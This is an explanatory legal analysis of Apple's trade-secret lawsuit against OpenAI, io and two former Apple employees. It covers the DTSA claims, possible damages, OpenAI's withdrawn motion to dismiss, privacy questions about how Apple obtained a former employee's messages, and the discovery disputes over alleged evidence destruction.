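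Apple also says OpenAI ignored a warning in February. Emails OpenAI published show that it did respond, but only about a phone call. On 23 February, Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, wrote to OpenAI's general counsel, Che Chang, about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. Gross then accidentally sent Chang an email meant for one of those employees, a Mr. Wang, thanking Wang for a phone call. Chang told Apple's in-house lawyers that the call had never happened and that Gross was lying. Gross explained the mistake the next day. OpenAI says Apple never raised the lawsuit's specific allegations at the time and then went silent for five months. However, Chang could see what Apple was worried about from the first email's subject line, and he doesn't ask about it in the published emails.

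The list of secrets Apple says the defendants took has grown from 104 in August to at least 481, Faisal reports. A longer list doesn't show that more people were involved, or that every item is a trade secret. The slides with Apple's costs may matter more to the claim against OpenAI as a company. If Tan sent them to colleagues, as Apple says, those colleagues can testify about whether they knew where the numbers came from.

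## What is Apple suing for, and what must it prove?

Apple makes six claims, or counts. In four, it accuses the defendants of misappropriation under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), the 2016 law that lets the owner of a trade secret sue in federal court. In the other two, it accuses Liu and Tan of breaking their Intellectual Property Agreements (IPAs). For each, Apple has to show that its account is more likely true than not, the usual standard in American civil cases.

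### The six counts

The table lists the counts Apple filed in July. In November, Apple proposed an amended complaint that would add the files Tan allegedly copied from his MacBook.

| Count | Defendant | Claim | Main facts Apple alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Liu | DTSA | Opened Apple's storage after leaving, took files, and got news of secret projects from Apple staff |
| 2 | Tan | DTSA | Used codenames to draw secrets out of job candidates, and took information out of Apple |
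| 3 | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group | DTSA | Ran those interviews, got into Apple's systems, approached suppliers using Apple's secrets, and induced partners to break their promises to Apple |
| 4 | io Products | DTSA | The same list as for OpenAI |
| 5 | Liu | Breach of IPA | Kept a laptop, downloaded files, and coached Peng on copying others |
| 6 | Tan | Breach of IPA | Used confidential information in interviews and for a competitor, and told candidates to bring their Apple work |

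Count four repeats the list of wrongs in count three word for word, which is awkward for Apple. Apple accuses io of getting into its systems, but the only person it describes opening the storage without permission is Liu, who joined OpenAI months after it bought io. The count makes more sense if the judge accepts Apple's argument that io and OpenAI are really one company. Apple also treats OpenAI's nonprofit and for-profit arms as a single defendant and doesn't describe anything the nonprofit did on its own.

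Apple could win on the contract counts even if a particular file doesn't qualify as a trade secret, because the IPA protects "Proprietary Information". But Apple can use these counts only against Liu and Tan, because OpenAI and io never signed the IPA.

Liu may never face the jury as a defendant. Apple says in a footnote that his employment contract has an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private decision-maker instead of a court. The clause makes an exception for preliminary injunctions, which are temporary court orders, so Apple seeks only those against him in counts one and five. Apple would normally have to go to arbitration to seek money from Liu, but it can still use his downloads at trial as evidence against OpenAI.

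Apple also cites section 1832 of the federal criminal code in the headings of its DTSA counts. Under that section, a person who steals trade secrets can go to prison for up to ten years, according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Only prosecutors can bring that charge, and Apple's right to sue comes from section 1836.

### Is the metal finish a trade secret?

The metal-finishing technique can illustrate the legal tests. Apple says OpenAI had one of Apple's partners carry out the multi-step process and misled the partner into thinking Apple had agreed.

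Apple must prove that it had a trade secret, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened damage. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, listed these elements in *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (2025).

Almost any kind of business or technical information can be a trade secret. The definition in section 1839, in govinfo's official copy of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, expressly includes techniques and processes, and it covers information that nobody has written down. The finishing process could therefore qualify even if Tan kept every step in his head.

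Apple must then show that it took reasonable measures to keep the process secret. Besides its contract restrictions on this partner, Apple says it requires suppliers to use guards and cameras, track confidential materials, and securely dispose of scrap from sensitive parts. These measures would probably be enough if Apple can produce the contracts and show that it enforced them. OpenAI's objection that Apple leaves former staff with access to files matters less here because the process was carried out in a partner's facilities. It would matter more if the instructions were also in the storage that Liu could open.

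The process must also have "independent economic value" because others don't know it. Apple has to show that a competitor would gain something by learning how it's done. Showing that the finish helps sell phones isn't enough, since every factory may already know how to produce it.

Before 2016, the legal test was whether the public knew the information or could easily find it out. The test now is whether people who could profit from the information know it or could easily find it out. For a metal finish, those people would include other device makers and finishing shops. Many aluminum products get their color from anodizing, an electrical treatment in an acid bath that builds up a surface layer able to hold dye. Most people couldn't describe the process, but finishing shops know it well, so Apple couldn't claim anodizing itself as a trade secret. It could claim an unusual sequence of steps,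 or settings that took years to find, unless an expert could easily work them out from a finished phone.

Apple and its partner may also dispute who owns the technique. Apple says it developed its finishes itself, but also that it works with this partner on "experimentation". If the partner came up with an important step, their contract, which Apple hasn't published, may decide whether Apple owns that step. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analyzed the complaint, advises companies to settle ownership of jointly developed know-how in their supplier agreements.

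### Did OpenAI misappropriate it?

A person can misappropriate a secret by acquiring it, disclosing it or using it, and Apple needs to prove only one of these.

Acquiring a trade secret counts as misappropriation if the person knew, or had reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. These include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy. Apple's allegation about the misled partner would fit the last two. But if OpenAI received only finished metal parts, without learning how the partner made them, it's less clear that OpenAI acquired the technique.

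Use seems to fit Apple's story better. OpenAI could use the process by having the partner run it, even if nobody at OpenAI saw the instructions. Tan may also have learned the process properly while working at Apple, but that wouldn't protect him, because someone who learns a secret under a duty of confidence can't use it for a new employer without the owner's consent. The partner's mistaken belief that Apple had agreed wouldn't count as Apple's consent, although it might help the partner if Apple sued it.

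Disclosure would mean, for example, that Tan explained the steps to colleagues who had never worked at Apple. Apple doesn't describe such a conversation about the finish.

Apple must also show what the people involved knew. Apple says Tan and other former executives knew the partner couldn't offer this work to others. By contrast, if a junior designer at OpenAI asked for a sample of every finish the partner had, and the partner included Apple's by mistake, the designer might have no reason to suspect anything. OpenAI's position would be worse if it learned of the mistake and kept ordering the parts.

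The DTSA allows reverse engineering and independent development, so if OpenAI worked out the finish from an iPhone's case or through its own experiments, dated lab notes and failed samples would help its defense. Lowenstein Sandler expects OpenAI to argue that some of the trade secrets Apple claims are really its suppliers' own abilities. That argument would be strong if the supplier offered the finish to other customers before it worked with Apple, but much weaker if OpenAI asked for "the Apple process" and said that Apple had approved it.

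Apple hasn't said where the partner is. If the work took place abroad, the DTSA could still apply, because it covers the conduct of American companies anywhere in the world. Apple can meet the remaining element, damage, fairly easily at this stage because a threat of damage is enough, but proving a dollar amount will be harder.

### When is OpenAI responsible for what its hires did?

Hiring someone who had Apple's secrets doesn't by itself make OpenAI liable for taking them. Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) quotes Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, as saying that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California. He added that if those employees took confidential documents and OpenAI is using them, "that is a problem for OpenAI".

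One way for Apple to hold OpenAI liable is to prove that OpenAI itself misappropriated a secret. Under section 1839, a company that uses a secret can be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that the secret came from someone who had taken it improperly or had promised to protect it. So it could be enough for Apple to prove that Liu's managers relied on his simulation of a circuit when they had good reason to think the design was Apple's, even if no one at OpenAI told him to download the schematic. A manager who saw a confidentiality label and asked no questions could still be found to have had reason to know.

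Courts generally treat what a senior officer knows about his own area of work as the company's knowledge. Tan runs OpenAI's hardware division, so he is a much greater legal risk to the company than Liu is. If he put Apple's manufacturing costs into slides about OpenAI's devices, as Apple alleges, OpenAI can hardly claim that only one junior employee knew about them.

Apple can also rely on the general rule that employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. Under this rule, Apple may not have to show that any manager knew, but it must connect the wrong to the employee's job. An engineer who opens a former employer's files to design a power circuit for his new employer's product is probably acting for the new employer. He isn't if he only keeps the files on a forgotten drive. A company policy against using other firms' secrets would help OpenAI, especially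 if managers enforced it, but it wouldn't necessarily free the company from liability.

Evidence of use matters a great deal, even though Apple doesn't strictly need it. If Apple proves only that Liu had 37 documents, OpenAI can say that he acted alone and that it gained nothing. The remedies would also be smaller. A court could order Liu to return the files, but it would have little reason to interfere with OpenAI's devices, and Apple could recover little from OpenAI for any benefit it received. The DTSA bases a royalty on the "disclosure or use" of a secret, so Apple couldn't get one for mere possession.

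### What a court can't do about people changing jobs

California voids non-compete agreements, and since 2024 it has let workers sue employers that try to enforce them, even if the workers signed in another state.

Under the DTSA, a judge can issue an injunction to stop someone from misappropriating trade secrets, but the order may not "prevent a person from entering into an employment relationship". Any conditions it places on a person's job must be based on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely on what the person knows. The order also can't conflict with a state law that protects people's freedom to work, such as California's section 16600.

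So Davila couldn't use the DTSA to stop OpenAI from hiring another Apple engineer merely because she knows Apple's plans, and Apple doesn't ask him to. If Apple proved that Tan had used its cost figures to negotiate with suppliers, Davila might consider a narrower condition, such as keeping Tan out of certain negotiations for a time. OpenAI would probably reply that this stops Tan from doing his job, which California law protects. An order barring Tan from using specific Apple figures would be legally safer but harder to police, since he can't forget them.

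California law could also make the contract counts harder to win. The state's courts generally enforce confidentiality promises, but not ones so broad that they work like a non-compete. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce confidentiality terms that would have effectively kept a trader out of his profession. Liu and Tan could cite that case if Apple tried to use the IPA to stop them from applying their "institutional knowledge".

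### How exactly must Apple describe its secrets?

A defendant can't show that it developed something independently, or found it in a textbook, until it knows what information the plaintiff claims as a trade secret. But the plaintiff has to give those details to a competitor. Johnstone calls this a "delicate problem". If the plaintiff has to be specific too early, it may reveal which information it values most, but if it can wait too long, it can search the defendant's files and then claim whatever it finds there.

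In paragraph 40 of the complaint, Apple describes five broad groups of secrets:

- hardware engineering and product design
- manufacturing and industrial design
- components such as batteries and displays
- testing and development methods
- suppliers and business operations

That wouldn't be enough at trial. A plaintiff can't rely on categories or "catchall" phrases, Johnstone writes. It must describe each secret with "sufficient particularity" to separate it from what people skilled in the trade already know. For the metal finish, Apple would probably have to specify details such as the order of the steps, the chemicals and the temperatures.

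The most doubtful item in paragraph 40 may be Apple's "systems-level integration knowledge", meaning its knowledge of how its suppliers, factories and teams work together. Apple calls this "a trade secret in its own right". A combination of facts can be a trade secret even if some of them are public, but this one will be difficult to separate from the experience of anyone who has spent twenty years getting phones made.

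The complaint doesn't have to settle these questions. *Quintara* was a dispute between two companies that analyze DNA sequences. The trial judge, William Alsup, sat in the same federal district as Davila. He ordered Quintara to list its secrets precisely before it could get evidence from the other side, and asked for numbered descriptions like the claims at the end of a patent. He then threw out nine of the eleven secrets because he thought the descriptions were too vague. Quintara dropped another and lost at trial on the last.

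The Ninth Circuit reversed his order in August 2025, holding that the DTSA doesn't require a plaintiff to identify its secrets with particularity at the start. Whether a description is specific enough is a question of fact, so a court should usually decide it at trial or on summary judgment, a ruling made without a trial when the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Until then, the plaintiff can refine its list as the two sides exchange information.

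Alsup had borrowed his rule from California's own trade-secret law. Under section 2019.210 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff suing under that law must identify a secret with "reasonable particularity" before it can start discovery about it. Plaintiffs often sue under both laws, but Apple used only the DTSA. Demers, Nemec and colleagues (2025), in *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures in DTSA Cases*, suggest that plaintiffs who want to delay detailed disclosure may now choose not to bring the state claim. Apple hasn't explained its choice, but the advantage is obvious. (The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether the California rule binds federal courts when a plaintiff does bring a state claim, as White & Case's *Ninth Circuit relaxes standard for pleading federal trade secrets claims in California* notes.)

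OpenAI still has ways to press Apple for details. Johnstone suggested a judge could limit early discovery to identifying the secrets, then rule against any that remain vague. A judge could also stop a plaintiff from relying on details it adds too late, or warn it that its next list is its last chance. Demers and colleagues advise defendants to keep challenging poor descriptions. OpenAI argued in an August motion to dismiss that Apple hadn't shown it owned "a protectable trade secret", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), but OpenAI has since withdrawn the motion.

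Apple's list has grown from 104 secrets to at least 481. Apple may be refining its claims as it learns more, which *Quintara* allows, or it may be adding whatever it finds on the defendants' devices. The public can't easily tell which, because the detailed list would normally stay under seal. Apple will probably have to choose a much smaller number before trial, since a jury could hardly consider 481 secrets one by one.

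### What Apple wants the court to do

Apple ends its complaint with 13 requests, known as the prayer for relief:

1. Judgment against all the defendants.
2. A preliminary and permanent injunction against actual or threatened misappropriation.
3. A preliminary and permanent injunction against possessing, using or disclosing Apple's trade secrets and confidential information.
4. A preliminary injunction against changing or destroying evidence.
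5. An order to return Apple's property and stop using its secrets.
6. A declaration that the defendants have no right to use Apple's information.
7. Damages for Apple's actual loss.
8. Money for the defendants' unjust enrichment.
9. A reasonable royalty, as an alternative to other damages.
10. Exemplary damages, which punish the wrongdoer.
11. Interest.
12. Attorneys' fees and costs.
13. Any other relief the court thinks proper.

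The permanent injunction could matter more to OpenAI than the money. Apple doesn't directly ask the court to ban OpenAI's speaker, but if OpenAI had built one of Apple's secrets into it, an order not to use that secret could force OpenAI to redesign the speaker or find another factory. Lowenstein Sandler warns that OpenAI might have to pause, rework or abandon parts of its hardware program. Apple also wants the orders to cover anyone "in active concert or participation" with the defendants, which could include suppliers that know about the order and help OpenAI break it. Apple would have to prove its case at trial to get a permanent injunction, while a preliminary injunction has a separate test.

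Apple's third request covers "confidential information" as well as trade secrets. Liu and Tan promised Apple they would protect such information, but OpenAI and io did not. The judge may therefore need a stronger reason to include ordinary confidential information in a permanent order against the companies.

People in a lawsuit already have a duty to preserve relevant evidence, but with the specific order sought in the fourth request, a judge could hold someone who deletes a file in contempt of court. Returning the files may not be enough, because a person can hand back a document and keep a copy. Under the DTSA, a judge can require active steps to protect a secret, which might include having an expert search devices and remove the copies.

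In exceptional cases, a judge who thinks an injunction would be unfair can let the defendant keep using a secret and pay a royalty for it. That might happen if a minor secret were built so deeply into a product that removing it would cause far more harm than the secret was worth. The DTSA also lets a judge order federal officers to seize property without warning, but only in extraordinary circumstances. Apple didn't ask for a seizure in its complaint.

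Apple has also demanded a jury trial. The jury would normally decide the disputed facts, including whether something was a secret and how much damage its misuse caused. Davila would decide whether to grant an injunction.

### How much money could Apple get?

Apple hasn't named a figure. It says only that it will prove the amount at trial.

**Actual loss** is what the misappropriation cost the owner, such as profits on lost sales. **Unjust enrichment** is what the wrongdoer gained, for example by avoiding development costs. A court can award both but can't count the same money twice. It can instead award a **reasonable royalty**, roughly the price the two sides would have agreed on for permission to use the secret. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add **exemplary damages** of up to twice the amount awarded.

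Suppose a company steals a rival's manufacturing process and uses it to launch a competing device. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owner's lost profits | $20 million |
| Development costs the wrongdoer avoided | $50 million |
| Wrongdoer's profits on sales it took from the owner | $10 million, left out because the owner's lost profits already cover those sales |
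| Damages before any punishment | $70 million |
| Maximum exemplary damages | $140 million |
| Maximum total | $210 million |

So "up to twice" means the total can reach three times the original damages. If the court instead uses a royalty, and the evidence supports 2% of the device's $500 million in sales, the royalty would be $10 million. Exemplary damages could add up to $20 million, for a total of $30 million. Damages for the same theft could therefore total $210 million or $30 million, depending on the method.

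Apple will have trouble proving actual loss. OpenAI had no device on the market when Apple sued, so it couldn't have taken any sales from the iPhone. Apple's main argument is that OpenAI was unjustly enriched by avoiding "the substantial investment Apple has made", which Apple puts at hundreds of billions of dollars over decades. That figure is little help in calculating damages, because it covers far more than the secrets at issue. The jury would have to estimate how much OpenAI saved by having, for example, a particular finishing process or test method, and how long it would have needed to develop its own.

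Courts also disagree about when a plaintiff can recover avoided costs. In *Epic Systems v. Tata* (2020), a case under Wisconsin law, the federal appeals court in Chicago upheld a $140 million award based on costs a competitor had avoided. But in *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), a DTSA case, the appeals court in New York threw out an award of about $285 million because the owner still had its secrets and could profit from them, and an injunction already stopped the other company from using them. Neither decision binds Davila. OpenAI could use *Syntel* to argue that Apple, which also still has its secrets, shouldn't get both a permanent injunction and OpenAI's avoided costs.

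A royalty would avoid some of these problems, but Apple would probably never have licensed its unreleased designs to OpenAI. Experts for each side would have to estimate a price for a deal that neither company would have made, and their estimates would probably differ widely.

To win exemplary damages, Apple must prove that the misappropriation was willful and malicious. It uses both words to describe the conduct of OpenAI and io, but only "willful" in its count against Tan. This may be a drafting slip, because Apple uses both words in its final list of requests. Liu's "LOL" message could persuade a jury that he acted deliberately, but Apple would still have to connect that state of mind to OpenAI.

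Employers must also tell employees, in confidentiality agreements signed or updated since May 2016, that they can't be held liable for disclosing a trade secret confidentially to the government to report a crime. An employer can't collect exemplary damages or attorneys' fees under the DTSA from an employee it didn't notify. Apple doesn't say in its complaint whether it gave the notice. Tan joined Apple long before 2016, so the rule may not apply to his agreement unless Apple updated it. The rule wouldn't protect OpenAI, because OpenAI was never Apple's employee.

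Apple could recover its attorneys' fees if it proves willful and malicious misappropriation, but it might have to pay the defendants' fees if they win and show that it sued in bad faith.

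## How does OpenAI defend itself, and has the case survived its motion to dismiss?

OpenAI says that Apple sued without proper warning, failed to identify any secret that anyone took, and relied on private messages it had no right to read. It made several of its arguments in a motion to dismiss, which it filed on 5 August and withdrew on 27 November, before Judge Davila ruled. So the case is going ahead, but no judge has found that Apple's complaint is legally sufficient.

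### Did Apple warn OpenAI?

In paragraph 14 of its complaint, Apple says that it asked in its February letter what precautions OpenAI was taking with Apple's information, and that "OpenAI never responded". Emails that OpenAI published show that its general counsel, Che Chang, did reply, but only to complain that Apple's outside lawyer, Gabriel Gross, had thanked him for a phone call that never took place.

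OpenAI says Apple's lawyers "emailed the wrong person after confusing two Asian last names". It says Apple admitted this in its August filing and also conceded that the call with Chang never happened. The warning itself went to the right person, and Gross said in February that only his second email, which he had meant for Mr. Wang, a former Apple employee, had gone to the wrong person. He blamed this on replying to the wrong email chain, but the second email begins "Dear Mr. Chang", so he seems to have mixed up the names too.

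OpenAI also says Apple told it that Apple was "resolving any issues". In Gross's email, that phrase refers to Wang, who had offered to cooperate with Apple in resolving any issues over information he had kept. In the last published email, dated 25 February, one of Apple's in-house lawyers confirmed that Gross's firm represented Apple and invited Chang to send the firm any further questions.

Chang therefore knew whom to ask about Apple's concerns. OpenAI didn't publish the letter, so the public can't tell how much Apple told him. Apple may not have mentioned Liu in it, since he had got into Apple's storage only two weeks earlier. Apple could also have written again in the four and a half months before it sued. Liu last opened the storage on 27 April, two months after the letter. Either company might have caught him sooner if it had followed up.

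Apple didn't have to warn OpenAI before suing. The letter matters mainly because OpenAI's liability may depend on what it had reason to know. A general warning would give a company reason to check its new hires, but the company wouldn't learn from it that a particular circuit diagram was stolen.

### Did Apple identify a secret and protect it?

When a defendant moves to dismiss, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they add up to a plausible legal claim. The judge can't decide who is telling the truth until there is evidence, so some of OpenAI's strongest language was irrelevant at this stage. Its lawyers wrote that it had "no use, need, or desire" for Apple's secrets, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI asks US judge to dismiss Apple's trade secrets case* (2026). They also called the complaint "rotten to its core", Apple's own phrase for OpenAI's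 hardware business (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Asks Judge to Toss Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026)).

The defendants' main legal argument was that Apple hadn't identified the secrets it accused them of stealing. iClarified's *OpenAI Asks Court to Dismiss Apple Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Prejudice* (2026) describes their final brief, of 26 August. In it, they argued that Apple had to name a specific secret, explain why the law protects it, and show what a particular defendant did with it. They said Apple had instead offered "vague categories and catch-alls" such as component architecture and supplier relationships.

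Apple answered on 19 August that this was a factual dispute to be resolved later, and cited the Ninth Circuit's *Quintara* decision. It added that describing its secrets in a public filing would give them away, MacRumors reports. That argument is weak because courts let companies file sensitive passages under seal. *Quintara* helps Apple more, but that appeal was about an order made during discovery, and a plaintiff still has to allege something a judge can recognize as a secret.

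Apple's best answer is probably paragraph 59 of its complaint. It identifies one presentation about making and testing logic boards, explains what is in it, and alleges that Liu downloaded it after leaving Apple. That covers all three steps for Liu, but Apple's July claims against Tan contain nothing as complete.

The defendants also argued that Apple hadn't taken reasonable steps to protect its secrets. They said Liu's login stayed active after he left, Apple asked him to help find files, and Apple employees used his login to download documents. The last point could matter at trial, since a colleague might have made downloads logged under Liu's name. According to iClarified, the defendants said all this came from Apple's own allegations, but Apple's July complaint mentions only Liu's continued access, so the rest must come from later filings or exhibits.

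Apple lists its precautions in paragraphs 42 to 52 of its complaint, including a yearly course on confidentiality and a practice of cutting off storage access when people leave. That practice failed with Liu, but the law requires only reasonable measures, and judges usually let a jury decide whether the measures were reasonable.

### Did the defendants take or use anything?

The defendants said Liu had downloaded the files at the direction of Apple employees and for Apple's benefit. They also said his message about still having access to the storage went to an Apple employee, after a colleague had asked him for help finding documents.

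The employee was Alyssa Peng, whom Apple says Liu was recruiting for OpenAI. The timing doesn't fit the messages OpenAI published either. Liu wrote to Peng on or around 9 February, but the colleague's last question before that, on 26 January, was about a shipping decision, and the question that led Liu to mention a storage folder didn't come until 5 March. There may be other messages that fit better.

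The defendants made a better point about Tan. They said he had asked candidates to bring "shipped" parts, meaning parts from products already on sale. If Tan used that word, Apple left out something important when it quoted his request. But the word wouldn't explain why OpenAI asked for prototypes, which normally haven't shipped, in its written instructions.

OpenAI supported its motion with text messages, its interview guide and a website that lists Apple's codenames. The website was presumably meant to show that someone could use a codename without inside knowledge. Apple objected that the judge should look only at the complaint. That rule has exceptions, including one for documents the complaint relies on heavily, and the interview guide might qualify if Apple took its quotations from it. But the Ninth Circuit warned in *Khoja v. Orexigen* (2018) against letting defendants use such documents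 to dispute the facts a plaintiff alleges.

OpenAI also appears to have made a mistake by calling its innocent explanation of Tan's conduct "at least equally plausible" as Apple's. Apple pointed out that the case goes forward if both explanations are plausible, a rule the Ninth Circuit stated in *Starr v. Baca* (2011). OpenAI therefore needed to show that Apple's explanation was implausible.

OpenAI and io argued separately that Apple hadn't alleged that anyone received a specific secret in an interview. They could draw on a recent ruling by Rita Lin, another judge in the same district, who dismissed a trade-secret suit against OpenAI by Elon Musk's company xAI. She held that asking a new hire about past work isn't the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. Her ruling doesn't bind Davila, and Apple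 quotes requests for parts and prototypes that go beyond ordinary questions about past projects. Still, Apple says almost nothing about how candidates answered, leaving it unclear whether the interviewers learned any secrets.

### The metal finish, harm and the contracts

Apple says OpenAI misled a supplier into using Apple's metal-finishing process. The defendants replied that this amounts to alleging fraud, and Rule 9(b) of the federal civil rules requires anyone alleging fraud to give details such as who said what and when. Apple gives neither a name nor a date. This was one of OpenAI's better arguments, but winning it might not have ended the claim. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *Vess v. Ciba-Geigy* (2003) would have allowed Davila to ignore the alleged deception and still consider whether OpenAI used the process without Apple's consent.

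The defendants called Apple's claims of harm boilerplate and said Apple's long silence after February showed it wasn't in a hurry. Delay is a better argument against an urgent injunction than against the lawsuit itself, since even a threat of damage can support a trade-secret claim.

The defendants also argued that if Davila dismissed the federal trade-secret claims, he could decline to keep the two contract claims, which are in federal court only because they accompany the trade-secret claims. Apple would then have to take the contract claims elsewhere. They said Apple hadn't responded to this point.

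OpenAI asked for dismissal "with prejudice", which would have stopped Apple from filing a corrected complaint. Judges usually give a plaintiff at least one chance to do that, as Judge Lin did with xAI. So even if OpenAI had won the motion, Apple would probably have refiled with more detail.

### Is Apple trying to stop people from leaving?

Claims Journal reports that OpenAI's lawyers called the case a "baseless and pretextual lawsuit" meant to make up for Apple's "shortcomings in the market for talent". They also brought up Apple's trouble adding AI to its products.

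Apple may well hope the lawsuit will make its engineers think twice about leaving, but that motive would not give OpenAI a defense to misappropriation. It could matter later if OpenAI wins and seeks its legal fees on the ground that Apple sued in bad faith.

### Could Apple read Liu's messages?

The defendants say the lawsuit depends on Apple's unauthorized monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026). iClarified doesn't list this among the arguments in the defendants' August brief. The alleged monitoring would be an odd reason to dismiss a complaint, but it could affect what evidence the jury sees.

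If the messages were iMessages, they could have reached an Apple-owned laptop without anyone at Apple intercepting them, because iMessage copies conversations to every device signed in to an account. A Mac stores its copy on its own drive. Liu's messages to Peng from his own phone would appear on her work laptop if she was signed in to her account there. His conversations with other people could also appear on a laptop he had left behind if his account was still signed in.

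Apple's complaint fits the first possibility. In paragraph 5, Apple says the "another computer" and "LOL" messages were on a former colleague's Apple-issued laptop, but it doesn't name the app. The second possibility is also plausible. The colleague whom Liu asked to sign him out of iMessage promised to "log everything out" but later reported signing out only of his iCloud account, and iMessage can have a separate login on a Mac.

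Several laws could apply, depending on how Apple got the messages:

- **The federal Wiretap Act** forbids intercepting messages. The Ninth Circuit held in *Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) that this means getting them during transmission. Reading old messages on a returned laptop wouldn't count, but watching new ones arrive in Liu's account might.
- **The Stored Communications Act** forbids unauthorized access to a service that stores messages. It could apply if Apple used a saved login to open Liu's iCloud account. Courts have generally not applied it to messages on a computer's own drive.
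- **California privacy law** is stricter in some ways. The state's wiretap law generally requires everyone in a conversation to consent, and its constitutional right to privacy applies to private companies. But a person suing over privacy must have had a reasonable expectation of it, and people usually have little on a work computer if the employer has told them it may inspect the machine.

*Sunbelt Rentals v. Victor* (2014), from the same federal district, closely resembles this dispute. Victor left for a competitor without unlinking his Apple account from his old company iPhone, so his new text messages kept arriving there, and his former employer read them. The judge dismissed his wiretapping, stored-communications and privacy claims, partly because Victor himself had caused the messages to go to the phone. Liu could argue that, unlike Victor, he asked someone to sign him out, but this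 would help him only if the messages came through his own account and not Peng's.

A New York court reached the opposite result in *Pure Power Boot Camp v. Warrior Fitness Boot Camp* (2008), where an employer had used a password saved on a work computer to open a former employee's Hotmail account. The court found that this violated the Stored Communications Act and largely barred the employer from using the emails.

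On Apple's version of events, its position looks closer to Sunbelt's. It would be much worse if OpenAI could show that someone at Apple had logged in to Liu's account or kept watching it. (OpenAI makes a wider complaint about Apple's access to former employees' accounts in its countersuit.)

Even then, Apple wouldn't automatically lose the messages as evidence. In civil cases, federal courts have no general rule excluding evidence that a private party obtained improperly, though a judge can exclude it as a punishment. Apple could also ask Liu and Peng for their own copies. The record of Liu's downloads comes from the storage system, not from his messages. But the "LOL" message is Apple's best evidence that Liu knew he still had access, and Apple also took many of its quotations about Tan and the interviews from messages on work laptops. If a judge excluded all these messages, Apple would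 have a much weaker case against OpenAI as a company.

### What happened to the motion

Davila had planned to hear the motion to dismiss on 1 October. It was instead on the agenda for 14 October, along with Apple's request for an injunction, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). At the hearing, he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, but he didn't decide whether to dismiss the case. His remark was a bad sign for OpenAI, because a plaintiff generally has to show more to get an injunction than to survive a motion to dismiss.

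OpenAI withdrew its motion to dismiss on the day it countersued. Under the federal rules, a defendant normally includes counterclaims in its answer, the document in which it admits or denies each allegation. The Straits Times reports the counterclaims and the defendants' general denial, but doesn't mention an answer. OpenAI may have withdrawn the motion because it expected to lose, or because it saw little point in challenging a complaint Apple was about to replace.

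OpenAI can still raise the arguments in the motion it withdrew. If Davila accepts Apple's proposed amended complaint, the defendants could move to dismiss that complaint. They could also wait until both sides have exchanged evidence and ask for summary judgment. By then, they would need to explain the schematic Liu allegedly used and the cost figures in Tan's slides, rather than just argue that Apple had described them badly.

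## What evidence must OpenAI hand over, and was any destroyed?

Much of the evidence about Liu's schematic and Tan's slides is on devices and accounts that the defendants control. In October 2026, Judge Davila ordered them to hand over copies of devices, interview material and private chats sooner than usual, but he refused to give Apple early access to OpenAI's research files. Apple says Liu told a colleague to destroy evidence. The defendants say Apple hasn't argued that either of them deleted anything. Davila has not ruled on this, and his discovery orders do not decide whether anyone stole a trade secret.

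### What a device can show

A forensic image is an exact copy of a device's storage. Experts work from the copy because opening a file on the original can change its last-opened date. The image contains the files and their metadata, such as when someone created, changed or last opened each one. A Mac often records the web address a file came from, and its system logs may show when someone ran a program or plugged in a drive.

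LTspice, the program Liu allegedly used to simulate Apple's circuit, normally saves a log and a results file for each simulation. Those files could help show which circuit he tested and when, even if he later deleted the schematic. They would be less useful for showing who ran the simulation, because a log links an action only to a device or account. The defendants already say that Apple staff used Liu's login for some downloads.

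These traces are easy to lose. A Mac overwrites many of its system logs within weeks through ordinary use, and a modern drive may permanently erase a deleted file soon after the user empties the trash. Resetting a recent Mac or iPhone makes its data unreadable even faster, because the reset destroys the key to the device's encrypted storage. A file deleted from iCloud on one device also disappears from the other devices synced to it.

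Wiping Liu's laptop wouldn't have erased the record of his downloads, since the storage company keeps its own logs. But those logs can't show what he did with the files afterwards. That is the evidence Apple needs most to hold OpenAI responsible, and much of it may exist only on Liu's devices.

### What Liu allegedly told Peng

In July, Apple sent letters to dozens of its former employees telling them to preserve documents, according to The Irish Times. On 31 August, Apple alleged that someone was destroying evidence, after its experts had first inspected the MacBook Liu kept when he left. The defendants had handed over the laptop that month, about six weeks after Apple sued, according to *Apple Claims Former Employee Stole Trade Secrets for OpenAI* (Wright, 2026).

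Apple said that Liu, after learning that it was investigating him, "sent instructions for destroying evidence" to an OpenAI colleague, who agreed to follow them. Wright identifies the colleague as Peng and dates the conversation to June, the month before the lawsuit. In a later brief, Apple alleged that Liu wrote to Peng telling her to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then to "start using them" more, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026), which summarizes Davila's order of 13 October.

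Someone who has just wiped a laptop might use it more to make it look normal. People often restore a device to factory settings before returning it or giving it away, but that wouldn't explain why someone about to return a laptop would start using it more. The timing also looks bad for Liu if he had just learned of the investigation. It isn't clear whose devices he meant, since Peng had left Apple two months earlier and should have returned hers. The full conversation might explain this.

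The defendants reply that Apple doesn't argue that Liu or Peng actually deleted or restored anything. Their reply has some support, since Apple found Liu's alleged instructions and traces of his March activity on the MacBook, which he evidently hadn't wiped. This doesn't show what happened to any other device.

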